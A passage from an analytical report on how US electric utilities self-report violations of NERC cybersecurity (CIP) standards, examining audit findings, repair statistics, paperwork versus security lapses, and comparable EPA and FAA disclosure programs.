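The first is an improvement in detection or candor, the second is a decline in security work, and the third is neither, but all three look the same in a count of self-reports.

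WECC lists several influences on the count, including the strength of internal controls, new versions of standards, and compliance problems that affect several related companies. The last can inflate the count considerably. If a parent company writes one faulty procedure for five subsidiaries, the region may receive five reports of a single mistake.

New rules probably don't explain the two rises that WECC singles out, because the patching and physical security requirements have kept the same version since 2016. The remaining explanations are more equipment, more lapses, or more reporting of lapses, and WECC doesn't estimate how much each contributed. NERC regards a high volume of self-reports as a sign of good controls, but the enforcers' 2026 plan also lists patching and physical security as risks that need attention. Both views are defensible, so the count alone isn't a good measure of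 success.

The number of companies is also changing. In May 2026, WECC was registering 144 new ones, mostly owners and operators of solar, wind and battery plants. They will add to the region's reports under whichever standards apply to them, regardless of how honest or careful existing companies are.

### How quickly do utilities make repairs?

Of the repairs utilities completed over the last five years, they finished about 80 percent within six months of reporting the violation, according to NERC. An earlier NERC figure was 73 percent. NERC concludes that utilities "continue to mitigate noncompliance quickly", which describes steady performance rather than improvement.

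Even this claim depends on the date from which repair time is counted. If a utility takes a year to notice that a dismissed contractor's login still works, and disables it on the day it files the report, the repair counts as immediate even though an intruder could have used the login for a year. Utilities finished the repair before reporting in 43 percent of cases, all of which presumably count as repaired within the six months. If the two figures cover similar cases, utilities took more than six months to finish roughly a third of the repairs still outstanding when they reported.

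The figure also leaves out repairs that utilities haven't finished. For violations reported in February 2025, any repair completed by the end of June necessarily took less than six months, while slower repairs were still in progress and did not count. A fairer measure would be the share of all violations reported in a given month that utilities had repaired six months later.

The years before FFT provide no good baseline. Lotterhos's 362-day average for late 2011 also included the time utilities spent preparing a report and enforcers spent checking the repair. Repairs may well be faster now, but comparing that average with an 80 percent share can't show it.

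A fast repair is also of limited use if the problem returns. NERC reports the share of moderate and serious violations that were treated more harshly because the utility had an earlier violation with the same or a similar cause. It has put that share at 14 percent over five years and, in August 2025, at less than 16 percent, which it describes as small.

But the figure covers only moderate and serious violations, which made up fewer than 10 percent of those that enforcers processed in the first half of 2025. It also depends on enforcers deciding to hold the earlier violation against the utility, and compliance exceptions generally don't count toward later penalties. A utility could evaluate patches late ten times for the same reason and receive ten compliance exceptions without affecting the figure. If leniency leads to poor repairs, they would most likely be found among these minor repeat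 violations. NERC monitors repeat violations more broadly, including those involving similar conduct, but its chart of them covers only the moderate and serious cases.

### How much do the sample reviews prove?

The recorded severity of cases has fallen considerably. In 2024, enforcers closed about 83 percent of cases as compliance exceptions and another 13 percent through FFT, leaving about 4 percent for Notices of Penalty. A decade earlier, only about 70 percent of violations posed minimal risk. Utilities may have become better at preventing dangerous violations or more willing to report trivial ones. Enforcers may also have rated violations more leniently, or closed the easiest cases first while clearing the backlog.

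NERC and FERC staff check the ratings through joint reviews. For the 2023 program year, they examined 30 of 888 compliance exceptions and 32 of 173 FFT cases and found no errors, which is only partly reassuring.

If enforcers had handled 83 of the 888 compliance exceptions wrongly, or about 9 percent, a random sample of 30 would contain between two and three of the bad cases on average. It would contain none about one time in twenty, which is the conventional statistical cutoff. The equivalent number for the FFT cases is 14 of 173, or about 8 percent. A quick rule for samples with no errors, dividing three by the number of cases checked, gives slightly higher limits of 10 percent for the compliance exceptions and 9 percent for the FFT cases.

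So the samples are consistent with an error rate of anywhere from zero to roughly 8 to 10 percent in each group. To rule out a rate above about 2 percent among the compliance exceptions, the reviewers would have had to check about 135 of them without finding a mistake.

The true error rate is probably well below the upper limit, because FERC's sample of 100 early FFT cases and the joint review completed in 2025 were also clean. RTO Insider reported that NERC said the two programs "are meeting the commission's expectations". Each clean sample makes a high error rate less plausible, as long as enforcers keep rating violations the same way. For example, two clean samples of 30 would lower the upper limit for compliance exceptions from about 10 percent to 5. This reasoning will be weaker once the shorter case files are widely used.

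NERC has also begun to examine the audits themselves. It observed a sample of those that the Regional Entities started in 2024, partly to judge whether someone else could reasonably reach the same conclusions. This is useful because the joint review covers case files, and an auditor who overlooks a violation doesn't create one.

For the same reason, the joint reviews can't measure candor. Even if the reviewers checked all 888 compliance exceptions, they would learn nothing about violations that managers chose not to report.

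### What FERC finds when it audits utilities itself

The Regional Entities look for unreported violations in their audits, and FERC staff have led a few CIP audits of their own every year since fiscal 2016. The FERC staff ask for records, interview employees, watch them carry out procedures, and inspect equipment on site. Staff from NERC and the Regional Entities take part, so the FERC-led audits aren't fully independent of the usual enforcers.

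FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) reports that most of the utilities' cybersecurity procedures met the requirements in the 2025 audits, though possible violations and security risks remained. FERC had summarized the 2024 audits in almost the same words. The 2026 report, which staff released on October 13, reached the same conclusion, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the consulting firm Ampyx Cyber.

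The details are more informative, because self-reporting can't easily reveal several of the problems. The most important concerned how utilities classify their control centers. A utility must rate a center as medium impact if it operates power plants with a combined capacity of at least 1,500 megawatts in one interconnection. FERC staff found that some companies had left small generators connected to local distribution networks out of this total. In one situation the staff described, a company operated more than 500 small generators with a total capacity above 1,700 megavolt-amperes, a unit closely related to megawatts.

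A utility that makes this mistake will rate its control center as low impact and conclude that many of the CIP requirements don't apply there. It won't set 35-day deadlines for evaluating patches on the center's computers, so it will never notice missing one. A single classification error can therefore hide many violations from an honest compliance department, and the low count of self-reports would look like good security.

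In 2017, FERC staff addressed how to count this generation, and in 2024 they warned about another mistake in classifying control centers. The problem came up again in 2026. Ampyx Cyber reports that affiliates and outside firms were controlling several operators' plants from a single point, and that the plants together met the medium-impact threshold even though each operator had rated itself as low impact. An operator looking only at its own plants would not see a violation.

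The enforcement totals leave out companies that have not registered with NERC, along with any lapses they may have had. FERC's auditors found new solar, wind and battery plants that were already selling power but whose owners had not registered. Several owners had planned to wait until every phase of their project was complete. One operated above the size threshold for more than a year before registering.

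Utilities also missed problems in work they had given to contractors. One hired a firm to review its firewall rules, which determine what traffic may enter or leave a network, but the firm never did the work and unnecessary connections stayed open. Another relied on a vendor to test its door-access system every two years and had no reliable way to tell that the vendor had missed the deadline. A third handed most of its compliance program to an outside firm without checking whether the firm did its job. FERC staff noted that poor oversight makes undetected violations more likely.

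WECC found a similar weakness when it reviewed self-certifications for 2025. Many utilities showed poor oversight of the outside firms that help protect their low-impact systems. The two separate checks suggest that utilities are worse at noticing their contractors' lapses than their own.

The 2025 audits also found two utilities that used cloud services to control access and could not show that they complied with the rules on personnel and system changes. Some vendors had advertised their services as compliant. The staff acknowledged that the current standards don't address cloud services and give utilities no clear way to comply. These utilities may have believed they had nothing to report.

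None of this shows that utilities conceal violations they know about. The published findings mostly describe misunderstandings and poor supervision, and open refusal to cooperate appears to be rare. In early 2026, WECC, which has more than 500 registered companies, took action three times because a company had failed to provide requested data. But FERC's reports don't record whether any audited utility knew about a problem and didn't report it.

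FERC's audits also can't supply an error rate. In 2025, staff audited "several" utilities without naming them, counting their violations, or explaining how they were chosen. Repeated findings of the same type are good evidence that self-reporting misses some violations, but they don't show how many or whether the number is falling.

### Data that would separate the explanations

A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake could help estimate what share of violations companies self-report. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. Self-reports can serve as the first catch and random audits as the second.

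Suppose utilities in a region report 200 patching violations in one year. Auditors check randomly chosen records and find 20 violations, 10 of which the utilities had already reported. The utilities are reporting about half, so the total is probably around 400. A few years later, self-reports have risen to 300 and auditors again find 20 violations.

| Already reported, of the 20 that auditors found | Estimated reporting rate | Estimated total | Likely reason for the rise in self-reports |
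|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75% | 400 | Better detection or more candor |
| 10 | 50% | 600 | More violations |

The real calculation would need far more than 20 violations, because the difference between 10 and 15 could easily be chance. Auditors would also have to pick records at random instead of concentrating on the riskiest utilities. Even then the estimate would be somewhat too optimistic, because violations that leave a clear record are easier for both the utility and the auditor to find, and both would miss those that leave little trace.

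NERC checks whether Regional Entities tell utilities about a planned audit 270 days ahead and send a formal notification letter 90 days ahead. The first notice gives a utility about nine months to search its records before the auditors come. To learn how much utilities disclose without the pressure of a coming audit, analysts should count only the violations reported before that notice.

Utilities could also report how many patch evaluations they had to do each year and how many were late, so that buying more equipment would not make their record look worse. Enforcers could compare the same companies over several years under unchanged requirements, so that new registrations and new rules would not affect the results.

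The time between the start of a violation and its discovery is probably the most useful figure that enforcers already have. WECC tracks it as a measure of how well utilities detect their own violations. If self-reports increase while detection times fall, utilities are probably looking harder, whereas if detection times stay the same, it is more likely that violations are increasing. The average could mislead at first, because a utility that starts searching properly may find violations that are years old, which would make its detection look slower.

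These measures would still not distinguish violations a utility missed from those it hid. To do so, auditors would have to ask when anyone at the utility first learned of each violation they find, and look for emails or work orders that confirm the answer. FERC staff already interview employees and examine such documents in their own audits, and could publish the number of violations that utilities had known about but not reported, without naming any company.

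## Do the reports concern security or paperwork?

An unsigned form and an unchanged password each count as one violation, so the totals don't show how dangerous the reported violations are. The FFT cases from 2011 and 2012 are more informative, because NERC published a short description of each one. The table below gives twelve that involve the CIP standards. Ten come from *NERC FFT Reports*, a set of summaries by the law firm White & Case, and two come from NERC's (2012) February filing. They illustrate the range of cases, but a different selection could give a different mix.

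| Kind | What went wrong | Found by | Main reason for the low risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | A document delegating authority gave the delegate's title but not the name | Auditors | Other documents identified the person |
| Paper | No proof that a senior manager had signed the method for identifying critical equipment | Auditors | The utility had no critical equipment |
| Paper | Fifteen late requests for exceptions from technical rules | Utility | Other protections were already in place |
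| Paper | A late exception request for devices, including a printer, that could not run antivirus software | Utility | The devices had acceptable protection |
| Paper | A poorly documented exception to the utility's own policy of monthly network port checks | Utility | The standard required only a yearly check |
| Paper | Security documents allowed 90 days to record system changes, instead of 30 | Auditors | No system had changed in that period |
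| Paper | Recovery procedures did not cover backups | Auditors | Staff were making backups anyway |
| Exposure | Passwords unchanged for eight months, under a policy requiring a change every 90 days | Utility | The policy was stricter than the standard |
| Exposure | A shared control-system password kept too long after two employees no longer needed it | Spot check | Both had lost physical access within a day and had no remote access |
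| Exposure | Security logs unreviewed for two months, and no record of who used shared accounts | Utility | Automatic alerts were running, and the logs later showed no problems |
| Exposure | Unneeded network services enabled on routers | Utility | The critical computers themselves were not affected |
| Both | An employee's new account gave access to critical facilities for 59 days without written approval | Utility | The employee was trained and had verbal approval |

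In most of the paperwork cases, the utility was doing any security work required but had not written, signed or submitted the paperwork on time. Late exception requests are the clearest example. When equipment could not meet a CIP requirement, a utility had to apply for permission to protect it another way, and White & Case lists dozens of late applications. One utility applied late for exceptions for card readers that could not run antivirus software because they had no operating system, which also meant that no virus could infect them.

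The exposure cases are less reassuring. The utility with the unread logs also could not tell who had used its shared accounts, which would have made misuse harder to trace. The enforcers rated the risk as minimal partly because no incident had occurred. FERC rejected that kind of reasoning a few months later.

None of the twelve involves a missed patch. The utility with the unneeded router services also lacked a proper written procedure for patching some of its software, but it was installing the patches. When a utility did miss patches, the enforcers could be much harsher. Crowell & Moring's *Delayed Self-Report and Poor Internal Controls Lead to Greater Penalties* describes a utility that did not identify patches it needed until a year after their release. The enforcers rated the risk serious, and the case ended in a Notice of Penalty.

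NERC no longer posts CIP cases, even in redacted form, so outsiders can't check whether today's compliance exceptions involve more paperwork errors or more security exposures, or whether their risk ratings are reasonable.

Two of the utilities in the table committed violations by breaking their own policies, which were stricter than the standard. One had promised to change passwords every 90 days, and the other to check its ports every month. A utility that promises only the minimum cannot commit this kind of violation, so enforcing such promises gives companies a reason to write weaker policies.

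In the case of the 90-day limit, NERC listed one mistake as four separate violations because several affiliated companies relied on the same corporate documents. Auditors found the error at one company, and three others reported it themselves. At least twelve of the 46 issues in that month's filing came from this group's shared documents. The three self-reports are weak evidence of candor because they followed an audit of a related company.

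### Too much writing or too little punishment?

Tom Alrich (2017), a consultant who writes about the CIP standards, argued that much of the money utilities spend on them does nothing for security. He put total spending on two recent versions of the standards "well into the billions of dollars", including staff time. He counts many self-reports and mitigation plans as "compliance paperwork", meaning documents that a utility produces only to prove compliance and would not otherwise keep as good practice.

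This test is better than asking whether a violation involved a document. A written backup procedure is worth having even without a regulator, because the person who restores a control system after an attack may not be the one who usually backs it up. A late exception request for a printer fails the test.

A utility that receives lenient treatment avoids a penalty but must still write up the violation, even if it self-logs. It may therefore put more effort into writing an account that will satisfy the enforcers than into fixing the problem.

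The files grew even though FERC tried to prevent this in 2012. When it approved the FFT program, FERC found that the information in NERC's existing guidance on self-reports was enough to document a case, and it told NERC, the Regional Entities and utilities not to collect more documents in anticipation of FERC's annual sample.

By 2024 NERC was making the same complaint as the utilities. It told FERC that its own processes often focused on documentation more than the risk warranted, and that the data was often out of date by the time a case closed. Robb, NERC's president, added that utilities have to report open violations to their boards, which makes them less willing to accept new requirements. The ISO/RTO Council (2024), which represents regional grid operators, supported NERC's plan for simpler handling of minor cases.

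Campaigners have pressed for more public disclosure about the utilities involved. Secure the Grid, a campaign website, hosts a copy of the February 2012 filing marked with the names of four registered entities. FERC released the names in 2021 under the Freedom of Information Act. After nearly ten years, they are unlikely to help an attacker, but they also came too late to put much pressure on the managers responsible.

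Both complaints can be true, since enforcers can require too much paperwork for a late form and still be too lenient about a password left unchanged for eight months. Shorter files would address the first complaint but could make the second problem worse, because FERC would see less of these cases and outsiders already see nothing of them.

### What enforcers learn from small violations

The main argument for the reports is that utilities repeat tasks such as patching so often that small failures are inevitable, and some of them matter. Rosemond, the Texas RE analyst, notes that attackers commonly exploit weaknesses in third-party software. A patch evaluation done two days late and a patch missed for a year are failures of the same process, and enforcers can tell them apart only if the utility records which devices were affected, for how long, and how dangerous the flaw was. The need for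 these details justifies a short, precise report, but hardly 16 months of questions.

Minor reports can also reveal a problem that many utilities share. In August 2025 WECC reported that violations involving security plans for low-impact systems had kept rising since the requirements appeared in 2020. Most came from weak physical security or poor precautions with laptops and other devices that workers connect temporarily. WECC focused its monitoring of lower-risk utilities on this area. The average time utilities took to detect these violations fell from nine months in 2023 to less than one month.

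WECC's attention may have helped, but the rules were also fairly new, and utilities may have worked through their oldest mistakes first. ReliabilityFirst saw a similar stream of low-impact violations in its region, many with the same causes, and responded with training and a 16-part series of articles.

Enforcers can use the standard cause codes to look for such patterns across regions. NERC's *ERO Enterprise Enforcement Cause Code User Guide* (2024) lists 18 of them. Each case gets one code for its root cause and as many as needed for contributing causes. The guide recommends asking "why" about five times. For a late patch evaluation, the answers might be, in turn, that an analyst was absent, that the analyst had no deputy, and that a manager never planned for absences. Enforcers began using the codes in late 2023, and NERC expected utilities to have them by mid-2025.

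Two of the codes apply when a utility or its vendor did the required work but failed to document it fully. NERC could publish the share of CIP cases with either code as a rough measure of paperwork violations, without identifying anyone. That share would be an underestimate, because a late exception request might be coded as a misunderstanding of the standard, and the missing backup procedure as a deficient procedure. The deficient-procedure code would also cover a utility that had no procedure and made no backups.

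The codes are only as reliable as the explanations they are based on. NERC and FERC staff found the root cause "clearly identified" in all 62 cases they sampled for the 2023 program year, according to NERC's annual report, as quoted by NAES, a power industry services company. But reviewers of a file can confirm only that the stated cause is clear and plausible. In ReliabilityFirst's firewall case, the real cause emerged only after further questions. Shorter files save time because enforcers ask fewer questions, so enforcers will have to be careful to keep the questions that reveal the real cause.

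Violations helped prompt the revision of at least one standard, CIP-014, whose rule on assessing the risk of physical attacks was vague. After FERC ordered a review of the standard, NERC used information from audits and enforcement to see how it was working. This is good evidence that enforcement records can expose a weak rule, but weaker evidence for collecting reports of minor violations, because FERC ordered the review and NERC did not say how many of the violations were minor.

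### Removing requirements that do little

FERC's 2012 order also suggested the more direct remedy of removing requirements whose violations posed little risk. NERC set up a project named "P 81" after the paragraph containing this suggestion. Its team looked for requirements that were administrative, redundant or mainly about documentation, and checked that removing them would leave no gap in reliability.

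In November 2013, FERC's *Retirement of Requirements in Reliability Standards* (2013) approved the removal of all 34 requirements on NERC's list. Eight CIP requirements were counted twice because they appeared in two versions of the standards, so the list contained 26 different requirements. One group of the eight concerned documenting exceptions to a utility's own security policy, the subject of the port-check case in the table. Every commenter supported the removals. FERC also withdrew 41 of its own orders to change the standards.

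FERC was satisfied partly because NERC could still demand necessary information under its Rules of Procedure. Removing a documentation requirement therefore doesn't always eliminate the need for the document.

Later removals did little to trim the cybersecurity rules. NERC began a wider review in 2017, and FERC proposed to retire 74 of the 77 requirements that NERC had identified, none of them in the CIP standards, according to Power Magazine. In the final rule, FERC (2020) traced the idea to the 2012 order but retired only 18 requirements, by the count in MRO's *FERC Order 902 Retires Six NERC Modeling, Data, and Analysis Reliability Standards*. FERC retired the six modeling standards in 2023.

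A separate review of the CIP standards, NERC (2021), recommended dropping the duty to name a senior manager responsible for CIP compliance and to document any change within 30 days, which it considered an administrative item with minimal benefit on its own. Several early FFT cases were about this duty, including some at utilities with no critical equipment to manage.

FERC's 2012 reasoning works for requirements like these but not for patching. Most violations of a valuable rule can be harmless, because utilities follow it nearly all the time and their lapses are usually small. A better test is what would happen if utilities stopped following the rule altogether. Very little would change if managers stopped signing a list that says the utility has no critical equipment, but intruders would soon have many more ways in if utilities stopped evaluating patches.

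Alrich accepts this distinction and would rewrite the burdensome rules instead of abolishing them. In *NERC CIP needs vulnerability management, not patch management*, Alrich calls the CIP standards "very effective" but says they take a huge amount of utilities' time and money. In an October 2024 post on Energy Central, Alrich singled out the rules on patching and on changes to computer systems, because utilities must document a huge number of actions on many devices. In a follow-up there that December, Alrich proposed risk-based requirements, which would set a goal and let utilities choose how to meet it.

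This would cut paperwork, but utilities might do the work badly, as some did with the CIP-014 risk assessment, which left much of the method to them. A looser rule would also make self-reporting harder. Under the present rule, an analyst can count 35 days and know whether the utility is in violation. If the rule only required "reasonable" management of software weaknesses, the analyst would have to judge what was reasonable, and a manager who preferred not to report could more easily find a reason not to.

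FERC faced a similar choice over the exception requests that filled the early FFT records. NERC proposed to let utilities decide, without applying for permission, when a system could not meet certain requirements. Utilities supported the change, complaining that they had to get approval again whenever they added a device to an existing exception, even if the protections stayed the same.

In its March 2026 order, FERC (2026) agreed to end the approval process but was unwilling to rely on audits alone. Without reports, it would not know how many exceptions utilities were using or what they were doing instead. It told NERC to set clear criteria, require a basic report on each use of an exception, and send FERC an anonymized summary every year. Under the new rules, a utility that installs another door controller with the same limitations will no longer have to wait for approval, but will still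 have to report the exception.

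## What happened when other regulators rewarded self-reporting?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency for self-reported violations since 1995, and companies have mostly used it to report paperwork failures. Unlike NERC, the EPA lets researchers see individual cases, so economists have been able to study what companies disclose, why they do it, and how they behave afterward. Aviation regulators have run similar programs for longer, and one failed badly at Southwest Airlines in 2007.

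### The EPA's terms

The EPA divides a civil penalty into two parts. One part recovers whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, such as the price of a filter it didn't install. The other, the "gravity" part, punishes the violation according to its seriousness. Under the Audit Policy, a company that turns itself in can escape the whole gravity part but normally still pays back its gains. EPA (2000) set nine conditions for this in its revised policy:

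- The company found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program.
- It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
- It came forward before a regulator or someone else would probably have found the violation.
- It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
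- It had not committed a similar violation in the past several years.
- The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and broke no order or settlement.
- The company cooperated.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets a 75 percent reduction in the gravity penalty instead of 100 percent, so the extra 25 percent is a reward for having searched. In either case, the EPA generally doesn't recommend criminal prosecution.

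The utility in the earlier example reported two contractors' lingering access almost four weeks after discovering it, so it would have missed the EPA's reporting deadline by about a week. The EPA's repair deadline is also much shorter than the twelve months utilities normally get for a compliance exception.

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. The EPA refused leniency because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. One case involved a release that forced a community to evacuate, and another involved an employee's death. The low number could mean the EPA was generous in judging harm and danger, or that companies with dangerous violations rarely came forward.

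The policy was still in use in 2025, under the second Trump administration. Kelley Drye's *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, reports that in the vast majority of disclosures the EPA asks only for the economic benefit the company gained from the violation, and waives even that if it considers the amount insignificant. For a small violation, this is much like a compliance exception.

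### Were the disclosed violations minor?

In March 1998 an EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations at 314 facilities of the telephone company GTE. Of these, 511 were failures at 229 sites to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The other 89 were failures to have plans for preventing diesel fuel spills. Ten more telephone companies soon settled another 1,300 violations, again mostly failures to report.

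Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, checked whether GTE was typical. They compared about 3,400 violations from 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 with roughly 21,000 violations from the EPA's ordinary enforcement in the same years. They measured seriousness by the fine the EPA proposed before any discount.

| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
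|---|---|---|
| Violations that concerned reports or records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Average proposed fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases, $527,236 in court cases |

Only about 290 of the disclosed violations concerned anything other than reporting or record-keeping. Disclosed violations also had a lower average fine than other violations in six of the eight commonly disclosed legal types for which the researchers had both averages.

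Three large cases supplied 44 percent of the disclosed violations, so a few telephone companies could have distorted the totals. But when the researchers counted only one violation per case, reporting failures still made up more than 70 percent. The EPA had also left the type of violation blank in many ordinary enforcement cases. Even if every blank had been a reporting failure, the share in ordinary enforcement would have been about 35 percent, far below the 91.5 percent among disclosed violations.

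A harder problem is that nobody knows the true mix of violations. EPA inspectors look for illegal discharges because they consider them important, so their cases aren't a random sample either. If companies commit reporting violations far more often than inspectors' cases suggest, an honest company's disclosures would mostly concern reporting too. Some reporting failures are also dangerous, because firefighters need to know which buildings contain sulfuric acid. The fines are therefore better evidence than the violation labels, although the EPA's records omitted about half of the fines in ordinary cases.

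Part of the explanation may be the EPA's own formula. Suppose the gravity part is a fraction *x* of the total fine *F*, and the chance of detection is *p*. A company that reports pays only the economic benefit, *F*(1 − *x*), while one that keeps quiet expects to pay *pF*. Leaving aside the cost of handling the case, reporting pays when

*x* > 1 − *p*

Whether a company gains from reporting depends on how the fine divides between economic benefit and gravity penalty, not on its total size. GTE's economic benefit was $52,264 and its gravity penalty was $2.38 million, or 98 percent of the total. Reporting would have saved GTE money on average even if the chance of detection had been only 3 percent. A factory that saved $900,000 by not treating its wastewater and faced a gravity penalty of $100,000 would gain from reporting only if detection were more than 90 percent likely. The policy therefore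 gives companies the strongest reason to report violations that saved them little money, which include most paperwork failures.

Pfaff and Sanchirico had the breakdown for only seven other cases. In five, the economic benefit was 2 percent of the fine or less. This fits the explanation, but seven cases are far too few to prove it. They also repeated their earlier worry that companies might confess to small violations to hide large ones. They suggested that paperwork failures might be cheaper to find, and that a company admitting to an illegal discharge had more reason to fear private lawsuits. Their data couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

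They also questioned whether the EPA should require disclosure, since a company that audits itself and fixes everything without telling anyone has done most of what the public wants. Their alternative was to reduce the fine whenever a company's own investigation had helped the EPA detect a violation, even if the company had not come forward. That would protect companies that look for violations, but the EPA would lose the chance to check the repairs and to learn from violations it never discovered.

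### Do inspections make companies disclose?

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, analyzed a large dataset on the Audit Policy and found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This suggests that the threat of enforcement and leniency together encourage self-reporting. If companies report mainly because they fear discovery, a regulator that responds to self-reports by cutting inspections will eventually get fewer reports.

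An obvious weakness of the finding is that regulators don't choose whom to inspect at random. They tend to visit facilities they already suspect, and those facilities may simply have more to disclose. An inspection may also teach a company about a rule it had misunderstood, so that it discloses a violation because it now understands the rule, not out of fear.

*Corporate self-policing and the environment* reached the opposite result, finding no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used the policy but had been caught breaking an environmental law. Large companies were more likely to disclose than small ones, and the violations they disclosed again tended to concern reporting. The study concluded that agencies can do relatively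 little to increase self-policing.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. Every company in the second group had been caught, so the group had probably had more contact with inspectors than the average business. If inspections encourage disclosure, comparing disclosers with a heavily inspected group will tend to hide that effect. Including companies that nobody had inspected recently would make the comparison more useful, but the researchers would not know which of those companies had violations to disclose.

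A tax experiment in Denmark avoided both problems by assigning audits at random. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Danish tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers and left the other half unaudited. The next year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers warning them that an audit was likely.

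The audits found almost no evasion on income that an employer or bank had already reported to the authority, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer reported. Both the earlier audits and the warning letters made people declare more of this self-reported income, but neither affected how much they declared of the income that employers or banks had reported. The authority chose at random whom to audit and whom to send a letter, so its suspicions can't explain the difference.

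The experiment is good evidence that people report more honestly when they expect an audit, and it shows that this matters mainly where nobody else holds a record. But a taxpayer who hides income keeps the money, while a utility that hides a late patch evaluation saves some staff time and perhaps avoids a little embarrassment. The size of the effect in Denmark is therefore no guide to its size among utilities. The taxpayers were also filing a return they had to file anyway, not confessing to violations, so the experiment is closer to self-certification than to self-reporting.

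### Did companies that disclosed behave better afterward?

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) offers the best available evidence on repair. It tests whether a company that discloses a violation, and so commits to regular self-audits, then has fewer accidents. It measures accidents by "one-time releases", which are toxic emissions outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank. A self-audit might prevent one by revealing a corroded valve or an untrained operator.

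The researchers matched each facility that disclosed with others in the same industry that had exactly the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. They did this because disclosers had recently received more attention from regulators than other facilities had. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. The researchers followed the facilities for up to five years and compared how the two groups changed. They analyzed accidental releases only at the smaller number of facilities that had to report their toxic emissions.

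| Change after disclosure, compared with matched facilities | All disclosers | Clean recent record | Earlier citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental releases per year | Down 20% | Down 23% | Down 7%, which could be chance |
| Clean Air Act inspections per year | Down 17% | Down 23% | No detectable change |

Before the disclosures, the facilities in the first analysis averaged 1.7 accidental releases a year. The drop was about one release every three years at each facility that disclosed.

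A clean record meant no violations or enforcement actions in the year of the disclosure or the two years before it. Facilities with clean records had fewer accidents and inspections after disclosing. Facilities with bad records that disclosed did about as well as similar facilities that didn't, and inspectors kept visiting them as often. The contrast between the two groups is less certain for accidents than for inspections, because a difference in accidents that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, which just misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

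The facilities reported their own releases, but less honest reporting probably doesn't explain why they looked safer, since a company that audits itself more carefully should notice and report more releases. A more serious objection is that researchers can match only on what they can observe. A new plant manager who cares about safety might start disclosing violations and also replace old tanks. Accidents would then have fallen even without the Audit Policy.

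That objection hardly matters to an inspector deciding where to go next. If facilities that disclose have fewer accidents, for whatever reason, it makes sense to visit them less. The objection matters a great deal to a regulator deciding whether to offer leniency, because the study doesn't show that leniency caused the improvement. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) carefully framed their results in terms of what a disclosure indicates. They found that disclosers had improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and concluded that the lighter enforcement they received was warranted.

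The regulators had not promised lighter enforcement. The EPA's official position was that self-auditing doesn't replace inspections, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret a disclosure. One inspector told Toffel and Short that a disclosure would make a facility seem less suspicious. Another thought a company with one mistake was probably making others.

Stafford (2007), in *Should you turn yourself in?*, also found that disclosure led to fewer inspections, this time under the hazardous waste rules. But facilities with poor records gained more than those with good ones, the reverse of the pattern under the Clean Air Act. Stafford concluded that companies might be able to disclose strategically to reduce later enforcement. If so, hazardous waste inspectors were giving the most relief to the group for which Toffel and Short found no reliable improvement. The two studies covered different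 laws and used different methods, so neither refutes the other, but together they suggest that regulators don't always reward the companies that improve.

In a later theoretical paper, *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, Stafford (2008) modeled how companies respond when they expect this relief. They audit, fix and disclose more. But if a company can choose between preventing violations and disclosing them later, disclosure can also replace prevention if it carries only a small penalty. A utility could in principle do the same by missing patch deadlines and recording each miss in its quarterly log.

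### How aviation regulators handle disclosures

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run a voluntary disclosure program for airlines since 1990. An airline that discovers it has broken a safety rule can avoid a civil penalty by notifying the FAA immediately, before the agency learns of the violation some other way. The violation must be inadvertent and must not cast doubt on whether the airline is fit to operate. The airline has to stop the violation at once, then agree with the FAA on a "comprehensive fix" and a schedule for carrying it out. If the FAA is satisfied, it closes the case with a letter of correction.

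Pilots, mechanics and other employees can report through a separate Aviation Safety Action Program, which protects the individual, not the company. A pilot who descends to the wrong altitude can report the mistake to a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union. The committee decides by consensus whether to accept the report and how to respond, such as by giving the pilot more training. If the committee accepts the report, normally neither the FAA nor the airline punishes the pilot. The protection doesn't cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

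The union's involvement matters because an employee may fear the employer more than the regulator. The CIP enforcers have no equivalent. An analyst who forgets a patch evaluation tells a manager, and the utility decides whether to tell anyone else.

Aviation also has an older, national system, begun in 1975, in which workers send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. Almost three decades later, the FAA and NASA still had "no formal national evaluation program" to measure its effectiveness, according to a US General Accounting Office passage that Toffel and Short quote. NERC's trouble in defining measures of success for its own program in 2015 was not unusual.

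On March 15, 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections of 46 Boeing 737s for fuselage cracks, which metal fatigue can cause as a plane is repeatedly pressurized. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights while overdue for inspection. Under both the FAA's inspection order and its disclosure program, Southwest should have grounded them until it had inspected them.

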